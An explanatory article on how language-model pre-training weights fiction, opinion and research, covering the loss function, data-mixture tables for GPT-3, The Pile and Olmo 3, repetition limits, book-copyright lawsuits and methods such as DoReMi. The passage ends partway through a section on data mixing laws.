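# How language-model pre-training weights fiction, opinion and scientific research

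## What it means to treat all text equally

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict how passages continue. The model processes and predicts text in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. A document is a single item, such as a web page, novel, forum post or scientific paper, and the corpus is the whole collection of documents. *Large Language Models* (2025), an overview written for physicists, gives the usual amount of pre-training as 100 billion to 100 trillion tokens.

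Fiction, opinion and research all go into the same corpus. Whether a model treats them equally depends partly on the loss function that training minimises and partly on how developers process the documents beforehand.

### The next-token loss

At each position in a document, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A probability of one half costs 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.61. Training adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, to lower the average over the corpus:

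$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d}\sum_{i=1}^{K_d} \log p_\theta(x_{d,i} \mid x_{d,<i})$$

Here document d has K_d tokens, x_{d,i} is its i-th token, x_{d,<i} is the tokens before it, and N is the total number of tokens. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) writes the objective as a plain sum over documents and positions. Dividing that sum by N turns it into an average without changing where its minimum is.

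The formula has no term for truth, genre or peer review. Suppose that "The capital of Australia is" occurs ten times in a corpus, nine times before "Canberra" and once, in a forum post, before "Sydney". If nothing else distinguishes the ten passages, the model minimizes its loss by giving Canberra a probability of 90% and Sydney 10%. If the counts were reversed, the probabilities would be too. *PretrainRL* (2026) describes pre-training as fitting the distribution of the corpus, and identifies the uneven frequency of facts in the data as a primary source of models' false statements.

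Truth can still matter indirectly, because knowing whether a text is truthful can make it easier to predict. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses a toy corpus in which each sequence contains two statements, each pairing a subject with an attribute. In a fraction ρ of the sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are picked at random from a list of |A| attributes. If a model doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of sequence, its best strategy is to give the correct second attribute a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A|. With invented values of one half for ρ and 100 for |A|, that probability is 0.505, and the average loss on the second attribute is about 2.97. A model that could separate truthful sequences from random ones would reduce the loss to 2.30. It can use the first statement to do this, since a correct one makes it about 99% likely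 that the sequence is truthful. The loss falls because the model predicts correct attributes in truthful sequences and random ones in the others, so training rewards the ability to distinguish them but doesn't reward truthfulness itself.

Tokens with equal weight in the loss also don't have quite equal influence. Each token is first the target of a prediction and then context for later predictions, but the loss on it covers only its role as a target. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) separates the two roles by placing the same corrupted tokens in one role at a time. The first word of a 200-token forum post can serve as context for at most 199 predictions, while a word early in a novel can serve as context for thousands, up to the length of text the model handles at once.

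### Three meanings of equal treatment

People who say that a model treats all text equally may mean that every token has the same weight in the loss, that every kind of text appears in proportion to how much of it exists, or that no document is labeled by type. A developer can keep or drop each of these properties independently.

The formula above gives every token equal weight, so longer documents count for more. A hypothetical novel of 120,000 tokens would supply as many loss terms as 15 papers of 8,000 tokens each, or 600 forum posts of 200 tokens each. Dividing each document's loss by its length would give documents equal weight instead, but then a token in one of those forum posts would count 600 times as much as a token in the novel. Treating all text equally therefore requires choosing between equal tokens and equal documents, and I see neither choice as neutral.

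The lengths in the example are realistic. In the scientific corpus that Qin, Huang and colleagues assembled for *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026), books average 84,396 tokens and cleaned papers average 8,172. Web pages are far shorter. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports a median of 244 tokens for a web corpus and 77,297 for a corpus of books.

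Proportional appearance concerns domains, the groups of documents that developers handle as one unit, defined by source, topic or format. Each domain D_k has a mixture weight w_k, the share of training tokens that comes from it, and the weights sum to one. Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, write the resulting distribution of training text as

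$$p_w(x) = \sum_{k} w_k \, p(x \mid D_k)$$

where x is a training sequence and p(x | D_k) is a uniform draw from domain k. The expected loss is then the average loss on each domain, multiplied by that domain's weight and added up. Doubling w_k has the same effect on this expectation as doubling the weight of every token in the domain. So equality per token holds among the tokens that training draws, and a developer can undo it among the tokens in the corpus without touching the loss.

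The number of epochs, or full passes over a domain, follows from the weight. If T is the total number of training tokens and |D_k| the size of the domain in tokens, then

$$E_k = \frac{w_k \, T}{|D_k|}$$

If a domain has 10 billion tokens and a weight of 2% in a run of one trillion tokens (again, invented numbers), the model trains on 20 billion tokens from that domain, so it goes through the domain twice (two epochs). Epoch counts are often fractional. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, trained on 5 trillion tokens, going through its data mix 1.2 times.

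When each domain's weight w_k equals its natural share of the corpus, the domain's size cancels out and every domain gets the same number of epochs. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) call this proportional sampling in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* and list it among the common defaults. They note that it is useful because it keeps the most-repeated domain from repeating more than necessary.

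Developers nevertheless usually depart from natural shares, though they still weight every token equally and leave documents unlabelled. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on OLMo 2's successor, gives enough detail to check this. The table compares the available text with the mix used for training. Its natural shares and epochs are calculated from the report's token counts.

| Domain | Tokens in pool | Tokens in mix | Natural share | Mixture weight | Epochs |
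|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 1.5% | 6.89% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 0.37% | 2.56% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.23% | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.68 |

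Proportional sampling would have given every source 0.64 epochs. Mathematical pages got seven times that, while Wikipedia stayed close to it. Calling the pool's proportions "natural" needs some caution, though, because the pool had already been heavily filtered and the mathematical pages had already been selected from the web.

It is hard to tell how far this generalises to commercial models. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which compares disclosures across successive model releases, finds that some later reports replace named sources with broader categories. Even when a report names a source such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, readers can't tell from the name which pages the developer selected or how it transformed them.

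### One document on its way to the model

Someone reading a short story on a small literary magazine's website can easily tell what kind of text it is. The magazine's name is in the banner, "Fiction" is highlighted in the menu, the author's name is under the title, and a short biography follows the last paragraph. The steps below follow Olmo 3's pipeline and note where other pipelines differ.

**Extraction** turns the page's HTML into plain text and discards boilerplate such as menus and footers. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) explains that older extractors such as jusText cut a page into blocks and classify each one by its length, link density and share of common function words. A linked byline of three words looks much like a menu item by those measures. The parser in *AICC* (2025) deletes header and sidebar elements before it looks for the main text, which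 would also remove the banner. Other projects discard this information on purpose. *Semantic Outlier Removal with Embedding Models and LLMs* (2025) includes an extraction prompt that instructs a language model to leave out author names, author biographies, blog names and dates. Under the scoring rubric in *ReScraper* (2026), an extraction that loses only "trivial pieces", such as a date or byline, still gets full marks for completeness.

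The choice of extractor also affects whether the story passes the filters that follow. Li and colleagues ran three extractors on the same web pages and applied the same filters to the results. Of the pages that passed with at least one extractor, only 39% passed with more than one.

The page's address goes into a separate record, so the training text omits it unless a developer adds it back. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained otherwise identical models on news articles with and without lines giving the web address, country and continent. Without those lines, each article starts at its title.

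Filtering in Olmo 3 starts with a blocklist of web addresses, then applies rules on length, symbols, repetition and language. These steps cut the collection from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. A web address can affect whether a document is kept, but it does not become part of the document's text.

Deduplication can change a story's apparent publisher. Olmo 3's data pipeline removes exact copies, then near-copies, keeping the version with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-copies. If another site had reposted the story and the crawler reached that site last, the magazine's own page would be removed. A further pass removes repeated passages of 500 bytes or more but keeps at least one occurrence of each, so a long note about the magazine that appears on all its pages might remain on only one.

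Before sampling, classifiers assign the story one of 24 topics and a quality score. Olmo 3 sorts web pages by topic and not by format, so a story about a chemist and an essay on chemistry could end up in the same group. The topic and score determine how often the story appears in the training data. In the report's illustration, the lowest-scoring 40% of a topic is removed and the top 5% appears seven times. The labels are not used after sampling. Freeburg describes them as metadata that "the gradient never touches" (the gradient is the signal that adjusts the model's parameters).

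**Packing** fits documents of uneven length into training sequences of fixed length. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes joining documents end to end with a marker after each, then cutting the result into sequences of about 16,000 tokens. Each token's context is limited to its own document, so the end of a recipe does not serve as context for the start of a story that follows it. The loss excludes the first token of each new document, which is a small exception to weighting all tokens equally.

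A short story fits into one such sequence, but a novel has to be split. Freeburg counts 283,267 tokens in *Moby-Dick* without its chapter headings, which makes 35 fragments of up to 8,192 tokens each. A title page at the front would appear only in the first fragment. The Beam developers also shuffle the pieces of long documents, so the other 34 would be separated from it, without Melville's name or the word "novel" attached.

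Cleaning also removes information from scientific papers and old books. Qin and colleagues used a language model to strip publishing information and reference lists from scientific texts. In one example, it removed the degree, the institution and the members of the jury from a doctoral thesis. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) removes library stamps, publishers' addresses and editors' credits from historical texts, with the sensible aim of keeping modern information out of a model of the past. Olmo 3's privacy filter removes many documents that link a named person to an employer, but keeps research papers on the grounds that their authors meant them for publication.

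### The cues that remain

The text itself still contains many clues to what kind of writing it is. A story keeps its dialogue and narrator. A forum thread can keep its replies, because *ReScraper* counts user comments as main content on discussion pages. Qin and colleagues' cleaning removed the reference list from a mathematical paper but left bracketed citations such as [DGM] in the text. Olmo 3 keeps arXiv papers in LaTeX, the typesetting code mathematicians write in.

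In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) had a language model write about the same invented government agencies in the style of different sources. The encyclopedia version lists an institute's divisions and annual budget. In the fan-fiction version, a tired mother drops her mail on the table and recalls reading about the budget somewhere. The researchers attached web addresses to the texts, but a reader could tell these two apart by style alone.

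Such cues are much better for identifying genre than reliability. Ahdritz and Kleiman also paired real Reuters articles with articles on the same events from websites that fact-checkers had marked as unreliable, and inserted a contradictory detail into each pair. Models were generally worse at picking the trustworthy version in these pairs than with the invented documents, and the researchers suggest that this may be because the writing styles were similar. A paper with fabricated data poses the same difficulty because it has the same kind of abstract, notation and citations as an honest one.

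## What the corpora contain and the weights chosen by hand

The amount of fiction, forum discussion, government text and research in a model's training depends on what its developers could collect and the weights they then set. Older corpora are the easiest to describe because most came from a few named collections.

### What the documented corpora contain

BookCorpus is a 2015 collection of about 11,000 free, self-published books, most of them novels. In 2018 Google trained BERT, an early language model, on 800 million words from BookCorpus and 2.5 billion words from Wikipedia, so almost a quarter of the training text came from these books. Bandy and Vincent audited the collection in 2021 and found only 7,185 distinct books and a strong skew towards romance.

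The Pile, released in 2020, is much broader. *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) describes it as 825 gigabytes of text in 22 smaller datasets, including Wikipedia, PubMed Central (an archive of biomedical papers) and the code-hosting site GitHub. Gao and colleagues, who built The Pile, set the weights by choosing how many passes to make over each dataset, from one for general web pages to three for Wikipedia. The table below groups their weights by kind of text and compares them with those of Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3.

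| Kind of text | The Pile | Dolma 3 pre-training mix |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 15.0% | no separate figure |
| Scientific papers | 26.8% | 14.5% |
| Court opinions, patents and parliamentary debates | 10.5% | no separate figure |
| Forums (Stack Exchange and Hacker News) | 5.8% | no separate figure |

The figure for books is much higher than the figure for fiction would be. Most of the book text comes from Books3, a collection of pirated books with a weight of 12.1%. *The AI-Fiction Paradox* (Elkins, 2026), by a literary scholar at Kenyon College, cites the journalist Alex Reisner's estimate that about two-thirds of the titles in Books3 are nonfiction, which leaves roughly 60,000 works of fiction. If the fiction and nonfiction books are about equally long, fiction from Books3 made up about 4% of The Pile. The other two book collections, BookCorpus2 and Project Gutenberg, would raise that to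 between 5% and 7%. This estimate excludes stories on ordinary web pages, which nobody has counted.

The table has much larger gaps for Dolma 3. Its web pages include stories, forum threads and agency reports, but the developers sorted those pages only by topic, so *Olmo 3* gives no share for any of the three. Even the figure for scientific papers is approximate, because most of it comes from PDFs that a crawler gathered starting from academic sites and paper repositories, and these could include government reports hosted on such sites.

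An earlier corpus from the same institute did list books separately. According to *Dolma* (2024), sampling every source equally gives a mix of 83.5% web text, 13.8% code, 2.5% reference material and 0.2% books. Social media is missing from the mix because that part of the corpus wasn't ready when the developers ran their tests. At 0.2%, books would have almost no influence unless someone deliberately raised their weight. *Dolma* says it is common practice to upsample "knowledge-intensive documents", which means drawing from them more often than their natural share would give.

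Some developers choose their sources by licence instead. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) contains 8 terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text, about ten times the size of The Pile. US federal documents carry no copyright in the United States, and many scientific papers have open licences, but nearly every novel of the past few decades is still under copyright. A corpus built this way can therefore include older novels such as *Jane Eyre*, but hardly any contemporary fiction.

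### GPT-3's mixture table

The best-known mixture chosen by hand is GPT-3's, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens from five sources. In the table, the natural shares are calculated from the token counts, and the other figures are OpenAI's.

| Source | Tokens available | Natural share | Mixture weight | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
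| Common Crawl (filtered) | 410 billion | 82.2% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 3.8% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2.4% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11.0% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

GPT-3's training used each Wikipedia token 3.4 times on average and each Common Crawl token 0.44 times, so Wikipedia tokens appeared 7.7 times as often. OpenAI said it sampled more often from sources it considered higher in quality, and accepted a small amount of overfitting in return. The GPT-3 paper reports no experiment that led to these sampling percentages.

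The published figures are also rounded, and some are inconsistent with each other. The formula for epochs gives 3.0 for Wikipedia, which would make the ratio to Common Crawl 6.8, but the table has 3.4 epochs. Rounding can explain that difference, since a weight of "3%" could be anything from 2.5% to 3.5%, but it can't explain the difference for WebText2, where a weight of 22% in a run of 300 billion tokens gives 3.5 epochs and the table has 2.9.

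WebText2 consists of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. These pages received 22% of the weight in GPT-3's pre-training, so Reddit had a large influence on the model without supplying much of the training text.

OpenAI gave the two book corpora, Books1 and Books2, a weight of 8% each. Elkins treats these weights as a sign of how much the company valued books, because both corpora were far smaller than Common Crawl. That reading is doubtful for Books2, since its weight is below its natural share of 11% and GPT-3 was trained on its tokens about as often as on those of Common Crawl. For Books1, 8% was more than three times its natural share, and each of its tokens appeared 4.4 times as often as a token from Books2. OpenAI apparently saw a difference in quality between the two, but it never documented what was in either, so outsiders can't tell whether that difference had anything to do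 with fiction.

### How Olmo 3's developers set its mixture

The data weights for Olmo 3 came partly from an automatic procedure that used small proxy models to predict how well a large model would perform if trained on a given mixture. The developers made several decisions that limited which mixtures the procedure could choose.

The developers first chose the sources, using for pre-training only those with enough tokens to affect a run of about 6 trillion. They saved smaller collections for midtraining, a second and much shorter stage on 100 billion tokens. They also ruled out repeating any domain more than about four to seven times, which capped the weight of every small source. When they replaced the general set of tests with one that emphasised question answering, mathematics or code, the procedure returned a different mixture, better suited to the skill tested.

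The order in which the developers worked also affected the weights. They first used the procedure to set the proportions of web topics and of the main sources. For the next round they fixed web text at 75% and code at 25%, and let only the balance between programming languages vary. They added the topics of the academic PDFs last, because those files were ready much later. Each round kept the results of the previous ones, which saved a great deal of computing but meant that the academic papers had to be fitted into a mixture that was already largely fixed.

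The resulting weights strongly favoured web pages about science, mathematics, technology and software development. None of the tests specifically measured how well a model could write a story or follow an argument on a forum, so the procedure had little basis for giving stories or forum discussions more weight.

Forum text has a more visible role in midtraining. The developers selected academically relevant sections of Reddit and had the language model GPT-4o mini rewrite posts and their comments as multiple-choice questions. These questions made up 5.9% of the midtraining mix, or about 0.1% of all the tokens in the two stages. In a 10-billion-token trial, a model trained on equal parts of these questions and web pages scored 3 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, than one trained on web pages alone.

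*OLMoE* (2024) had earlier reported that adding Reddit data to its mix gave no consistent gains, and that the reason was unclear. The new result doesn't necessarily contradict this. The rewriting put the Reddit text into the test's multiple-choice format, so part of the improvement may come from practice with that format and have little to do with what Reddit users wrote.

The main difficulty with small sources is that they have to be repeated many times to keep their weight as the rest of the corpus grows. Wikipedia's weight fell from 3% in GPT-3 to 0.04% in Olmo 3 because the amount of other text grew enormously and Wikipedia didn't. To give Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks 3% of Olmo 3's mix, the developers would have had to repeat them 48 times.

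### Why scarce text cannot be repeated without limit

A model learns less from its tenth pass over a document than from its first. After enough passes it starts to overfit, memorising its training documents and getting worse at predicting other text of the same kind. The usual rule of thumb comes from 2023 experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which the whole corpus was one limited source. Repeated text was almost as good as new text for up to about four passes, or epochs. Further repetition brought meaningful gains until about 16 epochs and none after about 40.

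In most real mixtures, only some sources repeat, while the web keeps supplying new text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied that situation in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, using more than 2,000 training runs at Apple. The models had 101 million to 805 million parameters and trained on about 100 tokens per parameter. In the main experiments, the scarce source was German web text, limited to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens, and English web text filled the rest of the mixture. Other runs used mathematical web pages, Wikipedia and scientific papers as the scarce source.

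The researchers varied the weight of the German text and measured the loss on German pages kept out of training. With heavy repetition, the loss first fell and then rose sharply. This rise depended on the number of repetitions rather than the weight itself, so the same weight could be safe with a large German collection and harmful with a small one.

The best number of repetitions increased with the length of training and reached 15 to 20, well above the old rule of four. With 50 million German tokens, the best weight was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for one with 539 million parameters. The larger model trained for longer, so if both used their full training budget, these weights amount to 19 and 20 repetitions respectively. Sedova and colleagues attribute the higher tolerance for repetition to the English text, which gave the models new material to learn from between repeats of the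 German.

At the same weight, larger models overfitted sooner because they memorise more easily, although they reached a lower loss before that happened. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that one threshold for repetition holds across model sizes, and a developer would be unwise to assume that a figure of 15 or 20 applies to a much larger model.

The researchers also fitted a formula for the value of repeated text. If a source has D unique tokens and the model sees it r times, they count its contribution as

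$$D_T = D\left(1 + r_1\left(1 - e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\right)\right)$$

where r₁ is a constant estimated from the training runs. With an invented value of 10 for r₁, four passes are worth 3.6 passes over new text, and 20 passes are worth 9.5. No amount of repetition could be worth more than 11. Adding the generic text gives the effective data for the whole run:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \tau D_T + (1 - h)\,D_{\text{total}}$$

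Here h is the weight of the scarce source, D_total is the number of training tokens, and τ is the value of one of the scarce source's tokens relative to a generic one. The generic text's contribution keeps growing as training continues, even after that of the scarce source has levelled off. The predicted loss on the scarce source is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \gamma h$$

where E, A, α and γ are also fitted. The last term is a fixed penalty for giving the scarce source a high weight.

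The formula describes diminishing returns better than overfitting. For any fixed weight below 100%, the effective data can only grow during a run, so the predicted loss can only fall, but in the experiments the loss in heavily repeated runs began to rise. The penalty γh lets the formula rank high weights as worse than low ones, but the formula can't predict when a particular run will begin to deteriorate.

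The formula from Sedova and colleagues is still useful for choosing weights. They compared each formula's recommended weight with the best one they had found by experiment, and calculated how much training the recommendation wasted. The median waste was 26% of training tokens for their formula and 88% for one that treated repeated tokens as new. Predictions were less accurate for models larger than those used in the fitting. This matters for the larger version of Olmo 3, which has 32 billion parameters, about 40 times as many as the largest model in the study.

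A developer can also define a small collection more loosely instead of repeating it. Sedova and colleagues tested this by lowering the cut-off on a classifier's quality scores. The top 1% of documents contained 26 million tokens, and the top 20% contained 982 million. Early in training, the top 5% produced the lowest loss. The top 10% overtook it after about 5 billion tokens, and by 30 billion tokens had reached a loss of 2.33, against 2.80 for the top 1%. They measured loss on the examples of good text used to train the classifier, so even by the classifier's own standard, accepting somewhat worse documents was better than repeating the best ones too often.

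The study's scarce sources include Wikipedia and peS2o, a collection of scientific papers, both of which developers often upsample. The researchers included both in the training data of a model with 101 million parameters. When the two collections were small, weighting them by size worked better than weighting them equally, which repeated the smaller one more. Equal weights did better with larger collections. Choosing the number of repetitions separately for each source, 35 for Wikipedia and 17 for peS2o, gave a lower average loss than any proportional mixture.

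The Apple results don't imply that Olmo 3's developers should have repeated Wikipedia 35 times. The experiments were designed to find the lowest loss on the scarce sources themselves, while a developer of a general model also cares about everything the extra copies would displace. The ceiling of four to seven repetitions can't have kept Wikipedia's weight low, since Olmo 3's training went through it only 0.68 times.

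Repetition also depends on how long a developer wants to train. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, describes midtraining mixes of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens. The developers had found that keeping the proportions roughly constant worked best, so they had to repeat the smaller sources as the mixes grew. They used questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums twice in the 100-billion-token mix, and used both these and the Wikipedia data four times in the 300-billion-token mix.

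### How copyright and access shape the mixture

A developer can only give weight to text it can obtain. The crawler that collected Olmo 3's academic PDFs obeyed robots.txt, the file that specifies what crawlers may fetch from a website. It also didn't bypass paywalls, so it missed any paper available only behind one, however reliable the paper was. The crawler found 238 million distinct PDFs, of which 108 million remained after filtering.

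Recent books are harder to get. Books3 came from a private file-sharing site called Bibliotik, and Meta also used LibGen, one of the "shadow libraries" that distribute pirated books and papers. Such sources can later become unavailable, even for research. Copyright problems have led to the removal of parts of The Pile, and results on the reduced version would no longer be comparable with earlier work. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) therefore used Dolma for its experiments.

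Much of what the public knows about the books Meta trained on comes from *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit that a group of authors brought in 2023. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), a page on a website that tracks such cases, summarizes the court's account of events. Meta downloaded LibGen in October 2022. In the spring of 2023, after employees referred the question of licensing to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, the company decided to train on LibGen's pirated books. It downloaded another shadow library, Anna's Archive, in early 2024.

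Elkins quotes internal messages from the same case. In one, a Meta employee called books "actually more important than web data" for training, and in others, staff described using LibGen as a "medium-high legal risk". Staff also discussed stripping copyright notices and other metadata from the texts, which could remove some clues to a book's genre.

In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Meta's training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. The ruling covers only 13 authors, who lost because they failed to offer meaningful evidence that the model harmed the market for their books. Chhabria added that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Weld (2026), in *Authors Must Wait To Appeal Meta AI Order In 'Tidy Package'*, reports that the authors can't appeal yet because in July 2026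 the judge postponed the question until he could present it together with other cases.

The remaining dispute concerns BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file normally upload parts of it to others. The authors argue that Meta distributed their books this way. According to TorrentFreak's *Uploading Pirated Books via BitTorrent Qualifies as Fair Use, Meta Argues*, Meta answers that it could not obtain the books without uploading, since Anna's Archive offered its collections in bulk only through torrents.

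By the end of October 2026, Chhabria had taken over three more suits by authors and one by publishers including Elsevier, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026). PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026) reports that the first trial over Meta's use of pirated books, in a case brought by Entrepreneur Media, is due to start on 3 May 2027.

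In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the other leading case, Judge William Alsup ruled in 2025 that it was fair use for Anthropic to train on lawfully acquired books and to scan print books it had bought. He also ruled that keeping pirated books was not fair use. The company had saved more than 7 million of them in a "central library" and wouldn't necessarily use them for training, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. On 20 July 2026 another judge gave final approval to a settlement of $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 works. Some authors and publishers left the settlement and are still suing on their own.

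The Bartz settlement is weak evidence of what any model was trained on. Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026) describes the payments as compensation for using pirated copies to train Anthropic's chatbot. But according to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026), Anthropic told the court that the datasets from the two pirate libraries weren't in the training corpus of any commercially released model. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't specify which purchased books Anthropic used or how it weighted them.

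The rulings so far make a book's origin at least as important as its genre. Under the Bartz ruling, a company that buys and scans a novel is in a much stronger legal position than one that downloads a pirated chemistry textbook. Developers who downloaded books in bulk for free did not have to choose which kinds to get, but those who buy them on a limited budget do.

This affects how much we can learn about fiction from the court records. Elkins notes that Books3 mixes prize-winning novels with romance, self-published erotica and novels based on fantasy games. She infers that the books weren't chosen for literary merit, and that scale, variety or some property common to many books may have mattered more. A simpler explanation is that someone may have downloaded an entire library and left the romance novels in because sorting them out would have taken more work.

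The litigation shows that developers valued large collections of books enough to take legal risks for them. In Elkins's assessment, it doesn't establish that fiction, as opposed to books in general, measurably improved performance. Most of the titles in Books3 are nonfiction, and long nonfiction also gives a model edited prose and connected passages of many thousands of tokens. Separating the effect of fiction from that of books in general requires training experiments that vary the fiction, such as Roland and So's with BERT.

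## Fitting the weights with small models

The small proxy models that developers use to predict good mixtures take little computation to train. In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a total of 512 with about 2% of the computation needed for a single 1-billion-parameter model.

### The common procedure

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the method behind Olmo 3's weights. It has three steps, which many other methods share:

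1. Train a set of proxy models, each on a different mixture, and score each one on the chosen tests.
2. Fit a function that predicts the score from the weights.
3. Find the weights with the best predicted score and train the large model on them.

Developers usually draw the mixtures for the first step at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of weights that add up to one. The score is often the loss on held-out text. For test questions it can be the number of bits per byte of the correct answer, which falls as the model gives that answer a higher probability. Lower is better in both cases, so the third step amounts to

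$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} f(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k w_k = 1, \quad 0 \le w_k \le \frac{E_{\max}\,|D_k|}{T}$$

where f is the fitted function and E_max is the largest number of epochs the developer allows. The upper limit on w_k comes from the formula for epochs given earlier. If the developer allows four epochs, a domain of 10 billion tokens can't get more than 4% of a run of one trillion.

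Statisticians have studied problems of this kind since at least the 1950s. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) explains that they are mixture experiments, in which the result depends on the proportions of the ingredients. Because the weights must add up to one, raising the weight of fiction means lowering the weight of something else. The proxy runs therefore measure what fiction contributes compared with the text it replaces, and this contribution can change when the other domains do.

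### DoReMi

DoReMi is older than most of these methods and needs only two proxy runs. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, wanted weights that would serve every domain well without tuning them to any particular test. They first trained a small reference model on the default weights, to find out how difficult each domain was for a model of that size. They then trained a proxy model of the same size while an algorithm adjusted the weights. The excess loss on a domain is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's, and the objective is

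$$\min_{\theta} \max_{w} \sum_k w_k \left[ L_k(\theta) - L_k(\text{ref}) \right]$$

where L_k is the average loss per token on domain k. Maximising over w puts the weight on the domain where the proxy is furthest behind, and minimising over θ trains the proxy to catch up there. The weights move gradually, with each step multiplying them by a factor that grows with the excess loss:

$$w_k \leftarrow \frac{w_k\, e^{\eta \lambda_k}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{\eta \lambda_j}}$$

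Here λ_k is the current excess loss, calculated after setting negative values for single tokens to zero. The step size is η, which the researchers set to 1. Suppose two domains start with equal weights and have excess losses of 0.3 and 0.1. Their weights become 55% and 45% after one step, and 60% and 40% after a second step with the same losses. The algorithm also gives every domain a very small fixed share so that no weight falls to zero. The final weights are the average over all steps.

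Subtracting the reference model's loss keeps the algorithm from giving more weight to text that no model can predict. Both models have a high loss on a list of random serial numbers, so its excess loss is small. When Xie and colleagues used only the proxy's loss, or only the reference model's, the resulting weights worked less well.

Xie and colleagues ran DoReMi on The Pile with 280-million-parameter models and used the resulting weights to train an 8-billion-parameter model. The table groups their results by kind of text. The default weights differ from those given earlier for The Pile because Xie and colleagues counted tokens, and token counts depend on how a model splits text.

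| Kind of text | Default weight | DoReMi weight |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 23.7% | 70.8% |
| Scientific and philosophical papers | 30.0% | 4.7% |
| Forums (Stack Exchange and Hacker News) | 10.0% | 2.9% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Books | 9.2% | 3.6% |
| Court opinions, patents and parliamentary debates | 8.5% | 1.4% |

The weight of arXiv papers fell from 10.5% to 0.4%, or from about 11 billion tokens to 0.4 billion in a run of this length. The weight of philosophy papers rose from 0.3% to 2.7%. The large model still predicted held-out text from all 22 domains better than one trained on the default weights, including the domains that had lost weight. Its average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 points higher, and it reached the other model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Finding the weights took 8% as much computation as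 training the large model.

Surprisingly, the model got better at arXiv papers despite reading so few of them. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable or very unpredictable text because there is little to learn from either, and that more training on the domains in between can then help with all of them. If they are right, a low weight for papers is weak evidence of their quality.

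The weights also depended heavily on the set-up. With a larger, 1-billion-parameter proxy, most of the added weight went to OpenWebText, a collection of Reddit-linked pages like WebText2, instead of the general web pages from Common Crawl. This proxy predicted text worse than an ordinary model of its size in all 22 domains, but its weights still sped up the large model's training. DoReMi reduced the weight of books in this corpus but made them a major source in GLaM, another Google dataset. Three rounds of the algorithm gave books 17% and forums 4% there, close to the 20% and 2% that Google had chosen by testing models on tasks.

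Yuan and colleagues rate DoReMi as unstable in their comparison of methods. Their alternative, Bayesian domain reweighting, learns a Dirichlet distribution over possible weights instead of a single set, and a small network supplies a starting assumption about that distribution. This should make the weights less likely to swing during training. Yuan and colleagues may be biased because they are promoting a rival method, but Liu and colleagues also report instability in methods like DoReMi, and the effect of proxy size in DoReMi's own experiments suggests the same problem.

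### Data mixing laws

The second approach looks for a formula that connects the weights to the loss. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, began with models of 70 million and 160 million parameters trained on five different mixtures of code from GitHub and web pages. After they subtracted a constant from the loss on either domain, the logarithm of the remainder fell in a straight line as that domain's weight rose. This suggested an exponential function, which they extended to any number of domains:

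$$L_i(w) = c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij} w_j\Big)$$

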